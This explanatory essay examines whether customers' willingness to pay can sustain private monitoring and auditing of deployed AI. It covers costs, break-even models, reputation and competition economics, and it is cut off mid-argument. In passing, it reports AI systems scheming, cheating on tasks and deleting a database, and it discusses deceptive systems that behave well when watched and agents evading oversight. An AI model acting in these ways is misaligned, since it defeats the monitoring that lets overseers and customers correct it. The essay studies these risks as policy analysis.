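# Whether customers' willingness to pay sustains private monitoring of deployed AI systems

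## What private monitoring of AI is, what it costs and who can pay for it

Private monitoring of AI means that companies and other private parties, rather than governments, watch, test or review AI systems in use and pay for the work. It includes software that scans a chatbot's conversations for dangerous requests, staff who read a sample of its answers, outside auditors who examine the company behind it, and certificates showing buyers that the system or company meets a named standard. Some laws require such checks. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, certain high-risk systems need an outside assessment before they can be sold. Where no law requires monitoring, it happens only if someone is willing to pay for it.

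An AI product usually involves two companies. The developer builds the model and sells access to it, and the deployer, normally the developer's customer, uses the model in its own business or product. One view is that deployers will pay for monitoring because a failing system costs them more than the checks do. Another is that competition drives monitoring out because firms that skip it can charge less. A third is that demand for monitoring lasts only where liability, insurance or legislation creates it.

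### Forms of monitoring

Automated checks run on live traffic, meaning the requests people send to a system and the answers it returns. In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a first check that is cheap to run, screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more powerful check. Deployers can also buy checks of this kind separately from the model.

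In human review, people read what the system produced. A bank might have two employees read a hundred of its chatbot's answers each week and flag the wrong ones. Certification schemes also use human reviewers. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Two of its six domains depend on credentialed human evaluators, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, a vendor's guide to the standard.

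A third-party audit is an examination by an organisation independent of the company under review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities in such an audit. Verification confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model, while evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. One of the paper's examples of current practice is a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. Audits further down the supply chain examine the finished product. The British Standards Institution (BSI), a standards and certification body, now tests chatbots and summarising tools for correct answers, factual consistency and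 toxicity, as reported in Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

Certification often follows an audit. An outside body publishes a statement that a system or company meets a named standard, and the holder can show it to buyers. BSI's scheme for the risk management of individual AI products gives successful applicants a certificate, a technical report and the right to a "Mark of Trust". The best-known certificate in the field, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management system by which an organisation governs its AI. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit body for computer security, explains that an accredited body first reviews the management system's documents and design and then checks how well it operates. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that such a certificate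 is evidence about the process of governance, and that evidence about a particular AI system's conduct requires a separate engagement directed at that system. AIUC-1, the standard for agents, combines an audit of the organisation's controls with adversarial testing of the agents themselves. Buyers can look up its holders in a public registry, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) extended to cover AIUC-1 in June 2026.

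These forms also differ in how long their results stay accurate. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They recommend examining slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, conducting a new review after a major release or incident, and monitoring the system's behaviour continuously with automated tools. Under this schedule, monitoring is a recurring expense, and a buyer who pays only once learns only how the system behaved at the time.

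### Published costs

Most of the cost of an automated check that uses a language model comes from the text it processes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives this cost as the number of tokens (word fragments) the monitor reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price. Those prices differ by roughly a factor of ten between cheap and expensive models. The cost also depends on how often the monitor rereads earlier messages. In a conversation of twenty equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after every new message processes 210 messages' worth of text, compared with twenty for a monitor that reads each message once.

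Published estimates of monitoring's share of running costs vary widely. Anthropic puts the extra computing for its newest classifiers at about 1%. For the previous generation it was 23%, according to the United Nations University article *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*. A research prototype in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) increased a model's response time by 28.4%, of which content moderation accounted for 9 percentage points. That figure is for time rather than money, and it comes from LLaMA-2-13B, a small, old model.

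List prices show why no single percentage can hold. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list, as of August 2026, offers OpenAI's GPT OSS Safeguard models, which classify text against a safety policy, at $0.07 or $0.15 per million input tokens depending on size. Suppose a deployer's system reads one million tokens and writes 200,000, and a Safeguard model then reads all 1.2 million. Leaving out the text of the policy and the monitor's short verdicts, which would add something, the US prices give these results:

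| Model the deployer uses | Model's own bill | Added by the smaller checker | Added by the larger checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (expensive) | $12.10 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheap) | $0.48 | 17% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E2B (very cheap) | $0.056 | 150% | 321% |

The check costs the same few cents in every row of the table. That adds almost nothing to the bill for an expensive model but more than doubles the bill for a very cheap one, so the pressure to drop the check should be greatest among sellers of cheap, high-volume services.

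AWS also sells ready-made filters called Guardrails. In December 2024 it cut the price of its content filters by 80%, to $0.15 per 1,000 text units, its billing measure for text (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). On its European site, the same kind of filter cost about €0.26 per 1,000 units in July 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock pricing*).

The cost of human review is the number of hours worked multiplied by the hourly wage. In a hypothetical case, a deployer has 100,000 conversations a month, and each takes three minutes to read. Reading 1% of them would take staff 50 hours a month, while reading all of them would take 5,000. This difference explains why firms that use people for this work have them read samples.

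Brundage and colleagues give loose estimates, "with very high uncertainty", of what it costs to audit the companies that build the most capable models. A limited audit, which takes from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on the company's own statements, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit that takes several months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical verification could cost several million dollars a year, though Brundage and colleagues consider the most demanding versions not yet feasible. Automation may lower these costs, though rising stakes may increase them again. Several co-authors work for organisations that perform or sell assessments, so they know the market but also have a stake in it. Outsiders can do little to check the estimates against actual invoices because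 developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts.

Certificates cost far less. The consultancy Elevate Consult reports that the certifier Schellman quotes $20,000 to $40,000 for first-year audits under ISO/IEC 42001, and that BSI's range is similar. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* attributes a lower range to BSI's guidance, $5,000 to $25,000 for the initial audit. It puts the total cost, including preparation, at $15,000 to $60,000 for small and mid-sized organisations and $80,000 to $200,000 or more for large ones. These figures are rough, since both firms are in the certification business, report the certifiers' fees second-hand and disagree about BSI's. An auditor writing in CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost* says the market is the most immature he has seen in thirteen years and that consultants are still working out what to charge.

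Customers also pay for more than the first audit. BSI's management-system certificates last three years. BSI charges an annual management fee and quotes for four years so that the quotation includes recertification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 usually takes four to eight weeks, which also takes up staff time. Biometric Update's account of BSI's new product schemes includes no prices.

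### The parties and the routes of payment

When an online shop answers its customers with an AI assistant, the developer is the company whose model the assistant runs on, the shop is the deployer, and the shopper is the end customer. An auditor may examine either company, and an insurer may cover losses when the assistant fails. A bystander may also be involved, such as a stranger whom a fraudster cheats with messages the assistant helped to write. The bystander has no contract with any of these parties and no say in how much monitoring they buy.

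A developer can run checks on all traffic and recover the expense through the price it charges everyone who uses the model. The deployer then pays for monitoring without choosing to, and may not know how much. A separate purchase, such as the AWS filters, shows demand more clearly, because the deployer can decline it and keep the model. Developers also pay auditors and certifiers directly. They take the fee out of profit or add it to the product's price, and they will pay it if the audit or certificate wins enough extra sales or prevents enough of their own losses.

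Insurance premiums are another way to fund monitoring. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that underwriters, the insurers who decide whether to cover a risk and at what price, may require independent evaluation as a condition of cover. But an underwriter may not want to pay for the evaluation. In the economic model of *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), if every client in a class pays the same premium, a more precise audit lowers the underwriter's margin, and the provider of the AI service gains what the underwriter loses. If premiums depend on each client's own record, the underwriter's margin does not change. The underwriter does not earn back what it spends on the audit in either case. The paper therefore proposes a disclosure or documentation standard that would let the party who values an underwriter's diligence pay the underwriter for it.

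Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from the leading developers together fund most AI assessment organisations today. They list alternatives, including payments from insurers, regulator-administered funds, industry-wide levies, and payments from business users in high-stakes sectors. The last of these would be the most direct form of customers paying for monitoring, and the paper presents it as a future possibility.

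### A break-even rule

Whether a buyer pays these prices depends on what monitoring saves that buyer. The rule below is an illustration constructed here, with invented figures, and not a finding from the literature. Let *p* be the chance of a failure in a given year, *d* the fraction of failures that monitoring prevents, *L* the loss from a failure, *s* the share of that loss that falls on the buyer, and *c* the yearly cost of monitoring. A buyer who weighs only average gains and losses pays if

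*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* ≥ *c*.

Society as a whole gains from monitoring if *p* × *d* × *L* ≥ *c*, because society bears the entire loss, whichever members it falls on. In the next three cases, monitoring costs $4,000 a year and prevents half of all failures.

| Case | *p* | *L* | *s* | Worth to the buyer | Worth to society | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $1 million | 0.6 | $6,000 | $10,000 | The buyer pays |
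| 2 | 0.5% | $1 million | 0.6 | $1,500 | $2,500 | The buyer drops it, efficiently |
| 3 | 0.5% | $10 million | 0.06 | $1,500 | $25,000 | The buyer drops it, a market failure |

The system is safer in case 2 than in case 1, so monitoring now saves less than it costs, even counting everyone's losses, and a buyer who cancels it wastes nothing. In case 3 the failure is as rare as in case 2 but ten times as large, and 94% of the loss falls on other people. The buyer stands to lose $600,000 in both case 2 and case 3, and so cancels in both. Someone who sees only that customers have stopped paying cannot tell whether monitoring is no longer worth its cost or is still worth it once other people's losses are counted.

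Under this rule, with the loss and share from case 1, the buyer stops paying for monitoring once the yearly chance of failure drops below about 1.3%, but society would want monitoring to continue until that chance drops below 0.8%. With the loss and share from case 3, the buyer's threshold is again about 1.3%, but society's is 0.08%.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a formal model in which the deployer adds monitoring until a little more would cost as much as the extra recourse against the vendor is worth. Here too, the deployer monitors more when more of the harm falls on it. It monitors less when switching vendors is expensive, because evidence of a fault is of little use to a customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave. The simple rule leaves out this effect of switching costs.

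It also leaves out fear of large losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, which grows with the investor's aversion to risk. By that reasoning, a cautious buyer might pay more than $1,500 in cases 2 and 3. But caution does not close the gap in case 3, because the expected return in their formula is private and excludes harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it.

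Disputes over private monitoring are about the terms of this inequality. One dispute concerns *p*, because the case for paying weakens if models become reliable or if monitoring prevents the failures that would remind people why they bought it. Another concerns *s*. Most of the cost in case 3 is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are not party to the sale. Contracts and courts can also change *s*. Tomei and colleagues note that AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep up sales. Such a promise shifts part of the loss from the deployer to the developer.

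The buyer also has to know *d*, but may have no way to find it out. Monitoring resembles a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, because a customer with worthless monitoring will usually go a year without failures, just as a customer with excellent monitoring would. This can lead to adverse selection, in which the worst sellers tend to be the keenest to enter a deal or obtain a label when buyers cannot tell sellers apart. Brundage and colleagues see this danger among developers, where careful firms pay for safety work and careless ones can make similar claims for less.

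Whether *c* is affordable depends on who pays it and how many share it. No single customer in the table could afford a $40,000 certification audit, but a developer could spread the cost over ten customers at $4,000 each, or over a thousand at $40 each. The developer then chooses the auditor, which raises the question of whether the auditor is independent. If each deployer pays for its own monitoring, its competitors' choices matter too. In case 3, a deployer that skips monitoring saves $4,000 and loses $1,500 on average, which leaves it $2,500 a year ahead of a competitor that pays. Market selection, in which more profitable firms grow at the expense of the rest regardless of what any firm intends, then works against the competitor that pays. In case 1, the deployer that skips monitoring falls $2,000 a year behind, so market selection works against it instead.

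## The case that customers will pay for monitoring

The economist Robin Hanson makes this case briefly in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He expects AI to develop within ordinary, lawful commerce, with many organisations supplying AI systems and the best system in each field facing several competitors of similar ability. He argues that when a system misbehaves, its maker and customers suffer most of the harm, so both have good reason to monitor and test it often. He says large organisations already do this in great detail, because it is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment their systems cause.

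In terms of the break-even rule, Hanson thinks *s* is high and *c* is low. If an online shop's assistant promises refunds the shop does not owe, the shop must pay them or lose customers, and the developer loses the shop's business if it moves to another model. It makes little difference whether the shop or the developer buys the monitoring, because a shop that expects to bear the losses will pay more for a model that causes fewer of them.

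In the Quillette essay, Hanson acknowledges that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways the customers cannot see, or to harm everyone a little, as with pollution, though he considers such cases rare. Where a failure might hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require liability insurance. His claim about voluntary monitoring therefore covers only losses that fall on the seller and the buyer.

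A month earlier, in *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) had relied more on timing. He predicted, in a passage quoted in the reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, that the transition to an AI-dominated economy would last roughly a decade, giving standard testing of large computer systems plenty of time to reveal faults. Timing also matters to customers, because they can punish a bad supplier only if they find the fault before it does lasting damage.

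### Safety as a condition of sale

In 2023, the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that a developer may be unable to deploy a very capable system at all unless it can align the system, or make it reliably do what its makers intend. Current alignment methods depend on people judging a model's output, and people cannot judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. A developer that cannot be sure its model will obey the law could hardly sell it across the whole economy. Aschenbrenner argued that a solution would be worth a great deal of money to a developer even if misalignment blocked deployment in only half of the possible futures.

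Much of the pressure he described comes from governments, journalists, employees and company boards. His argument therefore better supports the prediction that unsafe systems will meet resistance than the claim that customers would pay for monitoring if nobody else insisted on it.

A member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has argued that a company can sell a product that reduces extreme risks if ordinary customers have a milder form of the same problem. That overlap has grown since late 2024, when researchers began to observe small-scale versions of failures that had previously been theoretical, such as models that scheme or cheat on their tasks. Customers sometimes encounter such failures too, as when an AI coding tool from Replit deleted a database. A monitor that catches an agent deleting a database might also catch more dangerous behaviour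 in a later system.

The same author compares the possible market with IT security, which he puts at about 5–10% of the size of the IT market. He accepts that the share for AI safety could be much lower if alignment turns out to be easy, and that nobody has yet confirmed broad demand. He had a commercial interest, because the essay accompanied Apollo's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

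Monitoring can also earn money by making new uses of AI acceptable to the buyer. City AM's *Lack of trust in AI tempers Starmer’s tech push* relates the story of a North American bank that announced about 100 AI projects and could not start any of them until it had controls over data access and monitoring. The story comes from the founder of a company that sells such controls, so it is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. It adds a term to the break-even rule. If *g* is the yearly profit from uses the buyer would not risk without monitoring, the buyer pays when

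*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* + *g* ≥ *c*.

In case 2 of the earlier table, monitoring cost $4,000 and saved the buyer $1,500 in expected losses. The buyer would keep it if it also enabled at least $2,500 in extra profit. Demand for monitoring could then last even if failures became rare, as long as the buyer, its board or its own customers would not accept the system without it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that control is an ordinary business need because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. It predicts that market forces will therefore move a growing share of human work into specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. The essay does not expect firms to have a person approve every action, because that would cancel most of the benefit of automation and the product would lose to less safe competitors.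 Auditing and real-time monitoring preserve more of that benefit, since people step in only when something looks wrong.

The essay's main commercial example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. The essay presents the link between safety and success as causal. But Cruise fell behind largely because regulators, not customers, decided to take away its licence, and a car crash is far easier to notice than a wrong answer from a chatbot. The essay predicts that market incentives will be adequate in many cases and recommends regulation to fill the gaps.

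### Reputation and the seller's margin

A developer that customers pay to monitor its system can save money by quietly stopping, and a contract gives those customers little protection if they cannot prove that it stopped. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, explained how a seller might keep its promises without a court to enforce them.

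Their answer is a price above the cost of good quality, so that the seller has extra profit to lose. A seller that cheats saves the cost of quality until buyers notice, then loses their repeat business and the extra profit it brought. Rivals would normally bid the price down, but buyers who understand the mechanism distrust a price so low that the seller has no reason to be honest. Sellers compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if the firm loses its reputation, such as brand advertising.

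A simplified version, which does not appear in their paper, shows how large the profit must be. A seller promises monitoring that costs *c* a year and earns a yearly margin *m* from the customer after paying for it. The interest rate is *r*. If the seller keeps its promise for good, the margins are worth *m*/*r* today. If it stops monitoring, it earns *m* + *c* a year until the customer notices after *T* years and leaves, and that income is worth (*m* + *c*) × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)/*r*. Honesty pays at least as well when

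*m* ≥ *c* × ((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1).

With monitoring at $4,000 a year and an interest rate of 10%, the condition gives these figures:

| Years before the buyer notices | Yearly margin needed | Monitoring cost plus margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | $4,400 |
| 5 | about $2,440 | about $6,440 |
| 15 | about $12,700 | about $16,700 |

In case 1 of the earlier table, monitoring was worth $6,000 a year to the buyer. If the seller's whole margin had to come from the price of monitoring, the buyer could afford an honest seller only if the buyer would notice cheating within about four and a quarter years. But the margin can come from the whole product, so a developer that earns $15,000 a year from a customer, and would lose all of it if caught cheating, has reason to keep its promise even if discovery takes fifteen years. This favours monitoring by large, profitable developers over monitoring by small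 suppliers with thin margins.

Buyers rarely discover cheating on a fixed date. If they have a chance *q* of discovering it each year, the condition becomes *m* ≥ *c* × *r*/*q*. An unmonitored system in case 1 has a 2% chance of failing each year, so if a customer learns only from its own failures, the seller's margin must be at least $20,000. The required margin is much lower if customers tell each other about failures. With 100 such customers whose failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 87%, and if all of them leave when they hear of it, a margin of about $460 per customer is enough.

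That calculation overstates the seller's incentive to be honest, because monitored systems also fail, and one failure does not prove that monitoring stopped. Reputation works best where customers share incident reports and someone can establish the cause. If a fault never becomes visible, *q* is zero and no margin is large enough to keep the seller honest.

### Competition between deployers

Reputation concerns one seller's promise. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines how much safety a whole market buys when one developer supplies several competing deployers. The companies make their decisions in four stages:

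1. The developer decides how much to invest in the safety of its model, for example by collecting more training data.
2. The developer bargains separately with each deployer over the fee for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The deployers compete by choosing how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Only the deployers lose money directly when the model fails, but the developer can charge them more for access to a safer model. In Tsoy's example, the deployers are a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

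A deployer's cost of producing one unit is *a* + *b*/*S*^*β*, where *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the size of the penalty for imperfect safety, *S* is the effective amount of safety data, and *β* measures how quickly accidents fall as training data grows. If *β* is 1, doubling *S* halves the avoidable part of the cost. The effective amount of data, *S*, is *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the deployer's own data and *n* is the developer's. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because general data helps less with a particular deployer's task.

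Each deployer adds data until a little more would cost as much as it saves. If the developer has already supplied some safety, the deployer adds less, but total safety never falls as a result.

Competition makes each deployer want more safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take bookings from its rivals. The agency counts those bookings as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they only move from one firm to another. Deployers therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

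The size of the effect follows from Tsoy's formulas. They measure how similar the deployers' products are with *γ*, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With *N* deployers, a cost saving is worth (2 + *γ*(*N* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times as much to the deployer as to the industry. For five deployers and a *γ* of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3. If *β* is 1, each of these deployers aims for about 53% more safety data than would be best for the industry.

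When the calculation includes the benefit that customers get from cheaper products, the deployers in this example aim about 3% too low, so the result does not mean that they invest more than is best for everyone. That calculation still leaves out the harm customers suffer in accidents. More rivals can also reduce safety, because each deployer then has less profit to protect. Adding deployers raises total safety only when there are so many that the developer's own investment makes theirs unnecessary.

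The developer may invest too little for a different reason. Its safety work benefits every deployer at once, so the total return can be large, but the developer has already spent the money when fee negotiations begin and captures only part of the gain. Suppose the developer has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and *ρ* is 0.5. It then invests a quarter of what would maximise industry profit, as long as the deployers are also adding safety data of their own. The deployers as a group would pay for more, but they negotiate separately and have no way to arrange it.

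If each deployer makes up the developer's shortfall, the finished products are no less safe, but deployers waste money by paying many times for work the developer could have done once. If deployers add nothing of their own, the shortfall makes the products less safe.

Tsoy models safety training, so the results apply to monitoring only by analogy. Like training, monitoring reduces the cost of accidents, and a deployer can buy it separately, but it does not improve the AI system as training does. Tsoy also assumes that accidents cost the deployer money and that the deployer knows how much safety its spending buys, so the results are not evidence that either is true of real markets.

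It covers lower-impact errors whose frequency falls smoothly as training data grows, so it leaves out catastrophic risk. Researchers can estimate that curve for common errors like toxic answers or bad advice, but they have no comparable record for a disaster that has never happened. A disaster might also cost more than the deployer owns, and a profit-maximising deployer would then ignore part of the loss. The case for customer-funded monitoring is strongest for frequent, moderate failures that hurt the buyer.

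### What buyers say

Such failures appear to be common. BSI, which sells AI certification, surveyed 1,287 business leaders in nine countries in August 2026. According to Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026), 75% of the companies had an AI failure in the past year, and 92% of those had more than one. The survey's definition of failure included false statements, inappropriate chatbot replies and agents that did not work as intended. Of the companies with failures, 44% reported wasted working time, 30% security breaches and 27% financial losses. If these answers are roughly right, many buyers have losses of their own to prevent, which Hanson's argument requires.

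Most business leaders also say they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. Biometric Update, citing BSI, puts the share at 67%, but BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) appears to put it at 54% and to give 67% for leaders who would trust AI more if they knew more about the data behind it. Leaders who would trust validated tools more might still not pay for the validation.

Distrust seems to hold back use of AI. In an Ipsos survey of US consumers, cited by City AM, 31% said the main reason they didn't use AI tools more was that they didn't trust them to be accurate or useful. Only 7% mentioned affordability. A seller could reasonably conclude that better evidence of accuracy would win more customers than a lower price. But these respondents might prefer a better model to a monitored one, since either could give them more accurate answers.

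Reported behaviour is less encouraging. The research company GWI found that 84% of UK business leaders saw a significant risk of decisions being based on inaccurate AI output, but only 29% said they checked that output most of the time, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Another 36% used a different AI tool to check the answers. Many leaders who take the risk seriously do not spend the time needed to check the output regularly.

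BSI's respondents show a similar gap. In Mynavi News' *過去1年間でAIの雇用への影響が深刻化。日本では45%がAI導入で、若手・新入社員向けの雇用機会が減少と回答* (2026), 42% of the same 1,287 leaders said they used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. More than 40% thought that efficiency gains outweighed the risk of inaccurate information, and a similar share thought they outweighed the risk of data leaks. Employees who use unapproved tools also avoid any monitoring their employer has bought.

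### What buyers pay for

Spending on internal controls has probably grown. Mynavi News reports that the share of companies with an AI governance programme in BSI's surveys rose from 24% to 38% in a year. The consultancy KPMG found that 71% of organisations with an established return on their AI investment included cyber and data security among their AI budget priorities, compared with 36% of those still experimenting (ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus*). That gap is consistent with firms buying more protection once they have more to lose. But BSI and KPMG both sell services in this field, and a governance programme or a security budget may include little monitoring of what the AI does.

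The trade body techUK gives the largest figure. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* values the UK market for AI assurance, meaning services that evaluate AI systems and report on them, at more than £1 billion in 2024, with over 12,000 employees. That figure is gross value added, the value of the industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. The market is forecast to reach nearly £19 billion by 2035 under what techUK calls the right conditions. techUK also finds demand growing in defence, finance, health care and other heavily regulated sectors, so the total does not show how much customers would spend if regulators required nothing.

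Demand for one of the three assessment schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026 comes from legislation. The scheme covers high-risk biometric systems, including remote identification and emotion recognition, for which the EU's AI Act requires assessments from December 2027. Biometric Update describes it as a pilot that helps companies prepare, because BSI does not yet have the official designation it needs to issue the legal certificate.

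The performance test for language-model applications and the assessment of product risk management are voluntary, so they are a better test of private demand. The performance test covers the deployer's own data, prompts and safeguards, so the deployer is a natural buyer. The risk assessment uses a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. It suits developers whose products need no compulsory assessment.

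Some companies have already obtained a BSI mark for AI performance. BSI describes iVolution, which sells a product called LAIM, as one of the first in the world to do so. The facial recognition company Corsight later obtained the mark too, and its chief privacy officer said that companies earn trust through evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. These companies presumably expect the mark to help them sell, but their decision to obtain it does not show that any customer paid more for the marked product or chose it over a cheaper one.

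Other suppliers also expect demand. DEKRA, SGS and several TÜV companies, which are established testing and certification businesses, offer AI assessments. The large accountancy firms are launching AI audit services in response to growing market demand, according to BSI in National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*. Firms that invest their own money in a new service have a stronger reason to judge the market correctly than survey respondents do. But they may be preparing for future regulation, and some will misjudge the demand.

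None of the surveys above measured how much extra customers would pay for monitoring. A choice experiment could estimate this by offering business buyers the same AI service at several prices, with and without outside monitoring, and comparing their choices. Procurement records would show whether buyers reject cheaper suppliers that lack a certificate. The most direct evidence would be renewals of separately priced monitoring in industries where no law requires it, since a customer who renews has already seen what the service does.

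### Faults that customers cannot see

Hanson argued in the discussion below *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* that businesses track their revenue closely, so a firm would soon notice and investigate if unhappy customers began to leave in large numbers. His critic pointed to ordinary software, which remains full of bugs although customers dislike them. Firms often cannot tell which fault cost them a sale, switching suppliers is expensive, there are rarely more than a few comparable suppliers, and customers care about other features too. Software companies are more likely to catch bugs in payment and registration, which they watch closely because faults there quickly cost them money.

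That example supports part of Hanson's case, since it shows companies monitoring voluntarily where they can measure what failures cost them. It also suggests that voluntary monitoring will be uneven. A deployer might check its sales assistant for wrong prices but watch much less closely for subtle bias or bad advice whose effects appear years later.

Hidden faults raise a harder problem. The critic did not expect a system seeking to take power from people to misbehave in ways that cut its owner's revenue before it succeeded. Until then, customers would see a reliable product and have no reason to leave. Hanson had already addressed the concern that AI systems might deceive when they could get away with it. In the Quillette essay, he answered that people do the same, which is why organisations test them in unusual situations and monitor them more closely when circumstances change quickly.

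Replies in *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?* question the comparison with people. One commenter argued that tests which expose dishonest humans would not work against a sufficiently capable deceptive system. Another doubted that current methods let developers choose a model's values even roughly. A third disagreed, noting that GPT-4 behaved much better after its developers trained it on human feedback, and thought the improvement was unlikely to be all deception. Good behaviour in front of customers is some evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but that evidence is weakest for a system that can tell when someone is watching.

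Critics of Aschenbrenner agreed that developers must solve some safety problems before they can sell a product, but feared that work on those problems would draw attention away from problems that don't affect sales. A developer could then train its model to look safe, satisfy its customers and conclude that it had solved the deeper problem.

Apollo Research's argument is a partial answer, because a monitor that customers buy to stop data leaks and broken code could also record an agent's attempts to avoid oversight. But the supplier would have to look for those attempts deliberately, and it would earn nothing extra for this from customers who pay only for fewer visible errors.

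## The case that competition drives monitoring out

A supplier that searches for faults its customers will never notice has higher costs than a rival that does not, so competition favors the rival. Some people therefore predict that competition will drive monitoring out of the whole market, even if no firm sets out to monitor less.

The economist Armen Alchian gave the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Firms rarely know in advance which policy will earn the most, but those that happen to follow profitable policies grow, and other firms copy them. Alchian imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Soon only the travellers who happened to take that road would still be moving.

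Some companies that use AI might have staff read a sample of their chatbot's answers, while others never do. If customers pay no more for a checked chatbot, the companies that check have less money to expand. As the others outgrow them, the typical chatbot becomes less closely monitored, even though no manager has decided that checking is a waste.

### How fast a monitored seller would lose ground

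The invented figures from the break-even table illustrate how fast competition could drive monitoring out. In case 3, monitoring cost $4,000 a year and was worth $1,500 to the buyer. If a monitored seller charges $1,500 extra, the most buyers will pay, and just breaks even, an unmonitored seller makes $2,500 more a year on each customer. If it spends that profit on expansion, and each new customer costs $12,500 to win and equip, it grows by 5% a quarter while the monitored seller stays the same size. The ratio of monitored to unmonitored customers then falls by just under 5% a quarter, which would take the monitored seller from 50% of the market to about 27% in five years.

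The table below repeats the calculation for other premiums. In each row, the less profitable kind of seller breaks even and the other kind reinvests its profit.

| Extra price buyers pay for $4,000 of monitoring | Quarterly growth advantage | Monitored share after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (case 3) | 5% for unmonitored sellers | 27% | 12% |
| $3,500 | 1% for unmonitored sellers | 45% | 40% |
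| $4,000 | none | 50% | 50% |
| $6,000 (case 1) | 4% for monitored sellers | 69% | 83% |

Imitation could speed up the change, since a deployer that is losing customers can cancel its monitoring contract at once. Large profits could slow it, because in Alchian's account a firm survives as long as it makes some profit, even if another policy would earn more. A developer with a popular model could therefore pay for years for monitoring that customers don't reward, while a small firm with a thin margin could not.

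Competition drives monitoring out only when monitoring costs sellers more than buyers will pay for it and no rule or shared standard binds all sellers. When buyers pay more than the cost, as in the last row, competition spreads monitoring. Tsoy's competing deployers, who add safety because accidents raise their own costs, are in a similar position. If a rule requires every seller to spend $4,000 on monitoring, prices can rise across the market and no law-abiding seller gains by spending less. A voluntary industry standard has the same effect only if members cannot quietly abandon it.

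### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect that monitoring will become harder to pay for. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Their model follows two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result, or checking that the AI did the right thing, cannot fall as quickly because it depends on human time and experience. The two costs divide work into four zones:

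| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can check in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks with higher stakes, Catalini and colleagues expect more work to enter the Runaway Risk Zone. Competitors will still want to automate that work, and some will do so without checking the results.

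As AI work gets cheaper, firms save a larger share of their costs by skipping human checks. In a hypothetical example, an AI agent writes a report that takes an expert an hour, at $50, to check. Skipping the check saves a firm 56% of the total cost if the agent's work costs $40, and 99% if it costs 40 cents. In the second case, a competitor that doesn't check its reports can sell them for a tiny fraction of the price.

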